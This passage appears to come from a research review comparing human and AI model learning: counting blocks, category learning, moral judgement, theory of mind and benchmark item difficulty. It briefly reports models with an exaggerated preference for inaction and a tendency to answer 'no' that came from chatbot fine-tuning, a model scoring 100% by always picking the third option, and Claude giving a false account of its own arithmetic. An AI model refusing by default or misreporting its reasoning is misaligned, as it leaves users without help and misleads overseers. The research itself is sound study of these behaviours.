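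So for most objects, the encoder had passed on enough information to work out the counts, but the language model failed to use it. The gap between 65% and 3% somewhat overstates this failure, because the probe had been trained on the task and the model hadn't. After fine-tuning on 800 examples, with the encoder unchanged, the language model did about as well as the probe.

The last two rows separate seeing from reasoning. Anyone who knows how many blocks of each colour there are also knows which colour is most common. When the fine-tuned model was given its own correct counts as text, it named the most common colours correctly 99.4% of the time. From images of the same objects, it did so 40.8% of the time. It could easily work out the answer from the counts, but it didn't do this by itself. A person who had just learned to count the blocks would presumably use the counts to answer both questions,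 but the model had learned to produce the counts without making them a concept it could use in a new task.

The flat tiles show that depth adds a lot of difficulty, although they also removed hidden blocks and the need to combine two views. Many of the remaining mistakes came from confusing gold and yellow. Counting these as one colour raised the score to 89.8% on flat tiles but only 6.0% on solid objects.

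On other BedBench tasks, the best models were better than people at judging whether an object would fit into a container and whether it had a column above a certain height. But some high scores don't require vision. When one task had fixed multiple-choice answers, a model got 100% by always picking the third.

### Practice with space

Vision-language models learn much of what they know about pictures from captions, which tend to name things without saying where they are. Someone who posts a photo of a mug may write "my new mug", but will rarely write "mug with the handle on the left". In 2023, Amita Kamath and others examined LAION-2B, the public collection of captioned web images used to train the version of CLIP that Mason and colleagues tested. They found that it contained little data that could reliably teach a model spatial relations. Giving more weight to captions with prepositions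 such as "under" was not enough to fix the models' mistakes.

Researchers can also generate the missing text. In 2024, Boyuan Chen and others at Google used software to estimate distances and positions in 10 million photos, then turned the estimates into two billion questions and answers. Training on these made a model considerably better at such questions. The benefit may not extend to other spatial tasks. Tan and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, and none was better at mental rotation. All three scored 59%, which they could have reached by favouring one answer position. Their scores fell to between 39% and 48% with the prompts their developers recommend, which lead them to reason at greater length. Perhaps their training taught them to locate objects but included few mirrored shapes.

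Comparing children with models trained on similar experience would be a stronger test. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and others trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match several common words to pictures of the right objects. This shows that a network can learn some word meanings from a small part of what a child sees and hears, but doesn't show whether it can learn to rotate a shape. Tan and colleagues wanted to give their tasks to models trained on children's data, but had no access to any that could answer questions.

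Of the four causes of a mismatch, data coverage has the best support. A few hundred examples raised Qwen's score on counting coloured blocks from 3% to 68.6%, without any change to its design or encoder. The rapid progress during 2026 also suggests that models face no fixed limit, although companies don't disclose how much of it came from new data. The support is strong for this one counting task but much weaker for mental rotation, where more spatial training made no difference in the models tested.

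Input format and the order of computation probably contribute. Counting was far easier with flat tiles than with solid objects, even though the blocks and colours were the same. Written reasoning helped the BedBench models when they could put the steps into words. It raised their scores by about 14 percentage points on counting an object's different colours and on checking whether the object fits into a container, but their score on counting the blocks of each colour stayed at 1%. It's hard to describe each stage of turning an irregular shape in words, so a model that reasons in text may lack a good way to do what people do with a mental image. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

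There is no good evidence yet on whether networks and children differ in inductive bias. Their preferences could differ because of their design or because of what they have seen, and no study has matched their visual experience and then tested both on rotation. Even a network trained on years of video from a child's head camera would have seen only the results of the child's movements, whereas the child decides when to pick up a block and which way to turn it, and feels it turn. A fairer comparison would let the network control a hand or a camera while it learns.

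## Sorting objects by simple rules

Researchers can easily give a person and a network the same few examples of a made-up category, although nobody has matched a network's experience of space with a child's. In a typical experiment, a participant sees an object, guesses whether it belongs to category A or B, learns the right answer and goes on to the next object. The number of errors measures how hard the category is to learn, for people and models alike. Like the experiments with invented languages, these tasks test inductive bias, because several rules usually fit the first few examples. The person and the network have the same data only within the task, since both bring earlier experience to it.

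### Six ways to divide eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the classic experiment in 1961. Their eight objects covered every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Eight objects can form two groups of four in many ways, but there are only six types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role. Here is an example of each:

| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
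|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small black triangle | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Large black triangle | A | A | A | A | A | B |
| Small black square | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Large black square | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Small white triangle | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| Large white triangle | B | B | A | B | B | A |
| Small white square | B | A | B | B | B | A |
| Large white square | B | A | B | B | A | B |

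Type I depends only on colour. In type II, category A contains the black triangles and the white squares, so neither colour nor shape helps by itself. Types III, IV and V put black objects in A and white ones in B, with one exception in each category. In type IV, every object in A also shares at least two features with the small black triangle. In type VI, changing any one feature moves an object to the other category, so most learners have to memorize all eight.

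Adults found type I easiest and type VI hardest. They learned type II faster than types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard.

This order depends on the instructions, the objects and the learners. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reports that in later experiments type II was easier than types III to V only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Adults show a different order, I, IV, III, V, II, VI, when the objects differ in brightness, saturation and hue, which are hard to attend to separately. Children and monkeys also have particular trouble with type II, but the evidence for the rest of their order is limited. One study tested four rhesus monkeys, and another gave children aged 3, 5 and 8 only the first four types. A model that has difficulty with type II may therefore differ from adults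 who are looking for rules but still resemble other people.

### The length of a rule

In 2000, Jacob Feldman showed that people learn categories faster when they have shorter logical descriptions. To find the length for type II, one can start with a full list of the objects in A:

(small and black and triangle) or (large and black and triangle) or (small and white and square) or (large and white and square)

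This list mentions 12 features. Size makes no difference, so the list shrinks to "(black and triangle) or (white and square)", which mentions four and has no shorter equivalent using only "and", "or" and "not". The list for type I shrinks to the single word "black".

The shortest formulas for types I to VI mention 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10 features, respectively. The formula for type III, for example, is "(small and black) or (large and triangle)". These lengths fit the classic order well, except that types II and III tie. Length can't explain the other order, because the formula for type II is just as short when people find type II hard.

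Pape and colleagues explain both orders by how uncertain the category remains when a learner knows only some of an object's features. Before the learner knows any, the uncertainty is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. In type II, one feature leaves it at 1 bit. Two features remove it completely if they are colour and shape, but not at all if one of them is size, so the average over the three pairs is 0.67 bits. In type IV, any one feature leaves 0.81 bits and any two leave 0.5. The totals are:

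| | Type II | Type IV |
|---|---|---|
| Best features | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 = 2.31 |
| Average over features | 1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67 | 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 = 2.31 |

Type II should be easier than type IV for a learner who can pick out the most useful features, and harder for one who can't. Ranking all six types by their best features gives the classic order, while using the average across features gives the other order.

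### Claude 2 and networks trained on realistic tasks

In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on the six types. The prompt described each object in words, such as "Big Black Square", and listed the earlier answers with feedback.

They also used Claude 2 to invent about 10,000 realistic sorting tasks, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein content. They trained a small transformer from scratch on these tasks, then tested its in-context learning on the six types. A second transformer of the same design trained on artificial tasks in which a weighted sum of the features always determined the category. These are the average error rates:

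| Learner | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 4.6% | 12.7% | 21.6% | 23.1% | 23.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude 2 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| Network, realistic tasks | 9.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Network, weighted sums | 9.6% | 43.4% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 43.9% |

From fewest errors to most, Claude 2's order was I, IV, III, V, II, VI, the same as for adults who sort colours by brightness, saturation and hue. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but both networks have this order too. Jagadish and colleagues concluded that Claude 2 did not have human-like difficulties, because it made more errors on type II than on types III to V, but the adults sorting colours also found type II harder than those types.

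The rank correlation with the adults in the table is therefore 0.49 for all three, although the two networks differ greatly. For the one trained on realistic tasks, types II to V were nearly tied. For the other, type II was almost as hard as type VI. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to 15 experiments, including some on decision making, in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They write that the network trained on realistic tasks follows the human order of difficulty, but the error rates they report are still marginally higher for type II than for types III to V. Realistic training made the sizes of the gaps between types more like those in people, but it did not bring the order closer.

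The two networks had the same design, so the difference between 13.7% and 43.4% on type II must come from what they had practised.

### Where a preference for short rules comes from

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, gave a network a preference for short rules through practice. They also trained a network without this practice, starting from random weights, on nine labelled objects. It then gave each of 16 objects the same 52% probability of belonging to category A, so its answers did not resemble people's.

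They then had the network practise on 10,000 small sorting tasks. A program generated the rules at random, producing short rules more often than long ones. When the researchers then trained the network on the same nine objects, its answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers. The network also reproduced the classic order of difficulty for the six types, though type II became harder than type III when a larger share of the labels were wrong.

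The network's design did not change, so its new preference came from the practice tasks and depended on what they covered. In another experiment, the network matched people less well on a rule of the same form as type II. Marinescu and colleagues suggest this happened because such long rules were too rare in the practice tasks.

Networks can also prefer simple rules without such practice if they get enough training on the task itself. According to *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik found this in 2022 in networks trained from scratch. Hong's master's thesis, *Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), found insufficient evidence of this preference in transformers. The kind of operation in a task mattered more than the length of the task's description. However, Hong's descriptions were programs built from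 steps that a transformer can carry out, so a short program may not correspond to a short logical rule.

The evidence for language models is more consistent. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* tested Gemma 2 and Qwen2 models on rules about numbers, with labelled examples in the prompt. The models did better on simpler rules, meaning those that need fewer operators. The rule "less than 5", for example, needs only one. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found in four experiments that language models fitted people's learning of logical rules better than symbolic models with logical operations built in.

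People do not learn by perfectly searching for the right formula either. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a large experiment with 108 concepts, such as "blue or a circle" and "largest blue object in the set". Participants did much better than chance but were far from perfect.

A language model may share people's preference for short rules because it learned the preference from text. People wrote most of that text, and if they tend to explain categories by simple rules, learning to predict their explanations could lead the model to favour such rules too. The model may also have trained on descriptions of the six types, which psychologists have written about since 1961. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that the architecture itself favours short rules.

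Jagadish and colleagues similarly argue that even a close match between a language model and people would not explain why the model matches, because its training data is too vast and varied to analyse. According to *LECAT* (2026), how language models acquire categories from their training text is underexplored. One test would be to train the same architecture on two corpora, one with many short rules and one with few, and compare how many examples each model then needs. The source of the preference would matter less to someone who just wants a system to learn from few examples, whether about shapes or people's values.

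### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

Prior experience also changes what people find hard. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 207 people sorted cartoon bugs into good and bad ones. The categories were type V, so one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. For each person, the researchers trained a small network from random weights on the same 240 examples in the same order.

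People and networks both learned the rule first and applied it even to the exceptions. In the first block of 48 examples, people who received the bugs in mixed order got 44% of the exceptions right, worse than guessing. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell below chance before it rose.

The order of the examples made a large difference. The table shows how many learners followed the rule with its exceptions in the final test:

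| Order of examples | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase over time | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions decrease over time | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The first group had practised many exceptions just before the test, which could have helped them. To check this for the networks, the researchers added a final block with the same mix of bugs for every group. The advantage of starting with the rule shrank but remained, while the disadvantage of starting with the exceptions disappeared. People did not get this extra block, so recent practice may explain part of their results.

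The researchers chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to fit the human data, so the similar accuracy is less surprising. But the benefit of starting with the rule appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort different bugs, either by one feature or by a combination of two, as in type II. They then learned the type V task. Among people who had practised with one feature, starting the type V task with the rule raised the share who had learned the exceptions by the final block from 41.7% to 78.8%. Among those who had practised with two, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. So the order of teaching mattered more to people who had got used to ignoring all but one feature.

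Networks showed the same tendency, and Rubruck and colleagues examined their internal representations to find out why. The networks' representations of the eight bugs varied almost entirely along one dimension after practice with one feature, and along about three after practice with two. When the researchers kept these representations from changing during training, the type of earlier practice no longer affected the benefit of starting with the rule. This is good evidence that the compressed representation caused the effect in networks. For people, the researchers could only infer something similar from response times.

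### New facts about chess players

People and networks may learn the same examples but differ in what they can do with them. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught both a made-up ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability, which might run, from best to worst, Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and were then given the correct answer. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test included reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking, such as Lincoln and Kennedy.

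Of 72 participants, 54 learned the original statements well enough for the researchers to analyse their tests. They averaged 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when it put Presley first, a difference that could be due to chance. Three fine-tuned language models, DeepSeek 67B and two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, averaged 79% and 73% on the same two rankings. The models got every original statement right but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. They did somewhat better on pairs of names further apart in the ranking, especially the pair at its two ends.

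The models also needed more practice than people when they were fine-tuned. They took 35 repetitions to get more than 90% of the original statements right, while people took about ten. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the models needed only two repetitions. They also generalized better this way, but still less well than people, and they were more influenced by whether Einstein or Presley came first.

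The comparison favours people in some respects. The researchers excluded a quarter of the participants for learning too little, and those who remained could think about the ranking between questions. The fine-tuned models just had to complete each statement with "true" or "false". Every comparison between names further apart in the ranking required reversing at least one learned statement, so the models' failure to reverse may explain some of their other errors. The learning speeds also depend on the fine-tuning settings.

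Keeping the whole ranking in mind seems to have helped participants succeed. More than half said they had done this while learning, although nobody had told them to. In the test, people who used a ranking were about 10 percentage points more accurate and answered faster than those who didn't. Han and McClelland then gave one of the Llama models the complete ranking as a line of text, and it answered almost every question correctly. The model could use a ranking it was given, but fine-tuning on the separate statements had not led it to form one.

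## Moral judgement

In the sorting experiments, the researchers chose the rule, so every answer was either correct or incorrect. People also sort actions into right and wrong, but they often disagree about where a case belongs. A moral question can be hard to judge because the answer depends on what someone knew or intended. It can be hard to agree on, even if each person finds the answer obvious. It can also be hard to act on. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites studies in which models' decisions departed from their stated moral positions. Most research on models measures only how closely fully trained models agree with people.

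### What people find easy and hard

Children learn some moral distinctions early. Three-year-olds judge that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but that calling the teacher by their first name is fine if the teacher agrees. More than 100 studies support the view that preschoolers can make genuine moral judgements, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (Yucel, Hepach and Vaish, 2020), 66 children aged three and four and 64 university students watched a video in which someone either destroyed another person's artwork or played a game wrong. In every age group, viewers' pupils reacted differently to the two violations.

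Weighing intentions seems to take longer. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children about one child who broke 15 cups by accident and a disobedient child who broke only one. Younger children thought the first child was naughtier, and children put intention first only when they were 8 to 10, as *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* recounts. But in Piaget's story the difference in damage is large, and the child has to work out the intention. When later researchers stated the intentions plainly and made the damage less striking, children aged three to five could tell deliberate from accidental harm, according to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*. Some studies suggest that infants also respond to intentions. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* therefore considers a U-shaped path, in which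 preschoolers rely on outcomes more than either infants or older children do. The age at which children find a moral distinction easy thus depends heavily on how researchers ask about it.

Adults usually give intentions more weight than outcomes, though they sometimes blame people for accidents. They disagree over dilemmas in which every option harms someone or breaks a rule, and details of the story can change their judgements. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person onto the tracks. *A moral Turing test* notes that people are less willing to sacrifice the one person in the footbridge version, even though the numbers are the same.

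### Agreement with people's answers

Early research on models treated moral judgement as a prediction task. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found that one direction in the internal activity of BERT, a Google language model, correlated with people's views on what one should and shouldn't do. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two other early projects, ETHICS and Delphi. ETHICS, a dataset from 2020, tests whether models can predict people's responses to scenarios about matters such as justice, duty and virtue. Delphi is a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated Americans. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios and people's average ratings.

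Newer models also tend to side with the majority. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 items derived from ETHICS and give their reasons. The models often reached the same verdict as most people, but their reasons differed systematically, giving different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and whether an excuse counts. People and models that agree on familiar cases for different reasons may disagree on new ones. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, as Claude's false account of how it adds numbers showed.

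Models also differ from people in how serious they rate different kinds of wrong. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short stories with people's average rating of each story. The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty.

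A model may also recognize a wrong without recommending what people would do about it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four chat assistants with the advice that users of a Reddit forum endorsed on 11,565 posts about relationships. The assistants identified many of the same problems, but their advice differed most from the forum's where its users agreed most. On posts about abuse or threats to safety where users strongly agreed, the assistants recommended leaving about half as often. The forum's users aren't typical of people in general, and companies may train their assistants to avoid telling people what to do, so this gap may reflect how assistants give advice more than what they have learned.

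### Preferring inaction

The best-known contrast between models and people is in how they respond to features of a question that shouldn't matter. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 problems to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

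People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm they cause by acting, which psychologists call omission bias. This bias was much stronger in the models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job one hates because it helps others. Altruism alone can't explain this, because the models were no more altruistic than people when helping required a change.

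The models also tended to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked people and four models whether it would be wrong to do something and whether it would be wrong not to do it. People's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no", while the models' shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In another experiment, with 474 people, the team reworded dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

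*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the last experiment, in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version with only its original training on text did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In this family of models, then, the biases came from the training that turned a text predictor into a chatbot. Neither the network's design nor a lack of moral examples in ordinary text would explain why only one version had them.

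### What a yes-or-no answer measures

The models in that study date from 2024. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones on 20 established dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials, and split the effect of wording into parts. A model that answers "yes" expresses approval, but it also writes a particular word and may be picking the option printed first. Huang therefore asked each question in pairs that reversed one feature at a time. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses an action when "yes" stands for that action, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

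stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model chooses the action 30% of the time when choosing it means answering "yes", and 90% of the time when choosing it means answering "no". Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, a mild preference for the action, and its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model opposed the action, and someone who asked only the second would conclude that the model strongly supported it.

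Printing the two options in both orders also separates a bias towards the word "no" from a preference for the option printed last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest total bias when it answered without reasoning first, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the preference for the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna's measured bias was only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it was biased by +0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed. Reasoning reduced Sonnet's bias by 0.70, but in other models it weakened some of the effects and left others in place.

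The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and they vanished where it clearly favoured one answer. Huang also had the models answer in their own words and used other models to classify the answers. Of these answers, 97.5% expressed a clear decision, and the decisions agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). These models' judgements are therefore more stable than yes-or-no questions suggest, and part of the mismatch with people comes from the answer format. Huang did not give people the same reworded questions, so it's unclear whether people's answers also shift most when they are nearly undecided.

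*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models' high scores on a test of mature moral reasoning fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* examined the Moral Machine experiment's dilemmas about driverless cars with failed brakes, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

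### Spread and culture

A model's answers may match people's on average but vary much less. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that, on the Moral Machine dilemmas, larger models come close to people's overall preferences but are almost certain where people are divided. Majority agreement and correlation can both be high despite this difference. Suppose that 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of people approve of four actions, and that a model always approves of the first two and never of the others. The model agrees with the majority every time, and its correlation with people is 0.89, but its answers don't show that people are split 60–40 on two of the four actions.

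Part of this contrast comes from comparing one model with many people. A person asked the same question ten times would probably give the same answer each time. The spread in a survey comes mostly from differences between people, so a model that is almost certain may resemble one person with firm views. The lack of spread matters most to researchers who want to use a model in place of a group of participants.

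Moral judgements also differ between cultures, and a model's answers depend on the language of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models match people's judgements well in some languages and poorly in others. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings of how acceptable an action was across nine languages. The ratings differed most when a story alluded to institutions without giving details. When the story gave the details, the differences shrank to about the level found for stories without institutions. In Thai, the ratings were relatively permissive for the ambiguous stories and much stricter for the explicit ones. Perhaps a model fills in missing details with assumptions common in text in that language. But these results don't show that the Thai ratings match the views of people in Thailand.

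### Reading other people's minds

Judging whether someone meant harm requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 46 theory-of-mind tasks, most of them from psychology. They rewrote the tasks as 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, each with a short scene and four possible answers. The best models got more than 80% right overall.

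Tong and colleagues then picked out tasks that children master in a known order between birth and about age six. One of the earliest, the yummy-yucky task, tests whether a learner understands that other people can have different tastes. The last tests whether a learner recognizes that someone is hiding an emotion. Qwen-7B-Chat, an early Alibaba model, scored 5% on the yummy-yucky task and 71% on hidden emotions. The much newer GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the see-know task, which tests whether a learner can tell if someone who hasn't seen a thing knows about it. A considerable share of the models reversed the children's order in a similar way.

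Guessing would get 25% right, so Qwen must have consistently preferred a wrong answer, perhaps the food that most people like. Unlike Qwen, the adults who checked the questions had more difficulty with hidden emotions than with the yummy-yucky questions. Pairs of them always agreed on the yummy-yucky questions, but on only 86% of those about hidden emotions.

The result may still exaggerate how differently models develop. Tong and colleagues took the children's order from earlier studies, whereas LEVANTE-bench tested children and models on the same theory-of-mind questions. Children in the original experiments could watch faces and handle objects, while the models read a description and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.1 also wrote many of the questions, and the team revised or discarded items when human checkers disagreed with its answers. This could have raised its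 scores, which makes its 62% on the see-know task more surprising.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. Average accuracy was 90% or more on most questions from tasks that earlier AI benchmarks had used, but below 60% on many questions from tasks new to AI benchmarks. The yummy-yucky and see-know tasks were new, while the hidden emotions task was not. The models may therefore have had more practice with hidden emotions, the task that children learn last.

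These weaknesses could affect moral judgement. Someone who serves nuts to a guest with an allergy is much less to blame if they had no way of knowing of the allergy, so a model that is unreliable about who knows what could blame the wrong person. Tong and colleagues didn't test this. A model might also reach the right verdict from a word such as "accidentally" without working out what anyone knew.

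### Moral distinctions during training

Novels, news reports and online arguments are full of moral praise and blame. Models may match people's moral judgements because their training text contains so many examples, which is also why GPT-4 could decode rot-13. One way to investigate this is to track when moral distinctions appear during training.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose makers published 37 copies saved over the first 36,000 steps of training. Those steps covered about 76 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million per step. For each copy, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell apart the two sentences in pairs like those below. The table shows when the probes' average accuracy first reached 70%. The last column shows how well a simple program could separate the sentences using only the words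 they contained.

| Distinction | Example | Step | Tokens so far | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 86% |
| Positive or negative word | Excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 80% |
| Moral meaning from context | Lying to protect / humiliate a brother | 5,000 | 10.6 billion | 63% |
| Correct grammar | Handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 6,000 | 12.7 billion | 59% |

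The network learned these distinctions in an order that looks a little like children's development. It first distinguished harmful acts from neutral ones, and only later a lie told out of kindness from one told out of malice. But the order also exactly follows the last column, so the earliest distinctions may just be the ones that can be made from single words.

The network eventually learned more than a list of bad words. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds of context, such as the motive for an act or the person it affected, and tested it on a fourth kind that shared almost none of the key words. On the fully trained network, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a program that used only the words. This doesn't show that the network uses the distinction to make judgements.

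Three-year-olds have heard at most 40 million words, yet they can already tell moral wrongs from broken conventions, which is arguably a subtler distinction than the one between "betrayed" and "greeted". By step 1,000, the network had processed about 50 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough because step 1,000 was the first copy saved after training began, and the network could have learned to tell "betrayed" from "greeted" earlier.

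In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six moral foundations. Each probe picks out a direction in the network's activity, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. The average cosine between pairs was 0.26 for the foundations and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the network encodes the foundations as distinct but related.

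Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity form another. The study found no evidence of this grouping in the network, but the test could hardly have detected it. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

### Child-sized models

Few researchers have given moral tests to networks trained on a child-sized amount of text. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, trained two small networks on BabyLM's 10-million-word corpus and tested them on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions. They fine-tuned one network, Bebeshka, on each of four kinds of question, and it answered between 65% and 74% correctly. They gave the other, Zlata, only 15 examples in its prompt. It scored between 50% and 53% on four kinds of question,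 about chance for a yes-or-no question, but 72% on matching character traits to behaviour. Proskurina and colleagues suggest the trait questions suited the networks because such questions resemble the one-word replies common in transcribed speech.

They also report that their networks beat GPT-3 on several of the tasks. But the GPT-3 scores they quote are as low as 15%, far below guessing, which suggests that GPT-3 was marked more strictly. Bebeshka's result shows that a network pretrained on little text can learn to label moral scenarios from examples, but not what it had learned about morality from that text, because its fine-tuning data contained the moral labels.

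There seems to be no data-matched study of moral judgement in children and models. Researchers could run one by training networks of the same design from scratch on 10, 30 and 100 million words of the kind of language children hear. For each size, they could make a second corpus in which other text replaces the sentences that praise, blame or state rules. They would give the same short stories to saved copies of the networks and to children aged 3 to 10. Some stories would describe a harmful act or a broken convention, with or without an adult's permission. Others would vary the intention and the amount of damage independently, which Piaget's stories about broken cups did not do. Invented acts and customs would keep learners from relying on familiar phrases.

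Small networks are bad at answering questions, so the test would have to compare the probabilities they give to two endings, such as "that was wrong" and "that was fine", as BLiMP does for grammar. If only the networks trained on moral talk distinguished harm from broken convention, coverage would be the likely explanation. If the others did too, they must have learned the distinction from descriptions of what hurts people and what people want. If the networks learned the distinctions in a different order from children even with the same number of words, the cause could be a difference in inductive bias or something that no transcript contains, such as seeing another child cry.

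## Exam questions ranked by difficulty for people and for models

Most comparisons of people and models cover a few tasks or a few dozen items. Exam questions allow much larger comparisons because researchers have collected thousands of questions, each with a correct answer.

### Item response theory

The share of test takers who get a question right is a simple measure of its difficulty, but it can mislead. If only the best students attempt a question, it will look easy. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test taker together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is the formula that Frank used for vocabulary checklists, with questions in place of words:

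P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

Here P is the chance that test taker j, with ability θⱼ, correctly answers question i, with difficulty βᵢ. A test taker with an ability of 1.5 has a 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27% chance on a question with a difficulty of 2.5, and a 73% chance on one with a difficulty of 0.5. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

If everyone answers every question, the Rasch model ranks questions by difficulty in the same order as the share of wrong answers does, and adds only a convenient scale.

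### Thousands of models as test takers

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, treated language models as the test takers. They used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models on standard benchmarks, to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. They compared these rankings with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of steps in a written solution. The last column gives some of the rank correlations.

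| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models | Correlation with human measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for all measures |
| GSM8K | School maths in words | 1,319 | 5,870 | 0.49 (steps) |
| MATH | Competition maths | 1,324 | 4,437 | 0.56 (answer length), −0.08 (steps) |
| MMLU-Pro | Many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | −0.28 (answer length) |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 0.42 (question length) |
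| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 | −0.13 (answer length) |

Most of the other correlations were below 0.3. The 0.56 is less certain because the paper omits it when listing the moderate correlations elsewhere.

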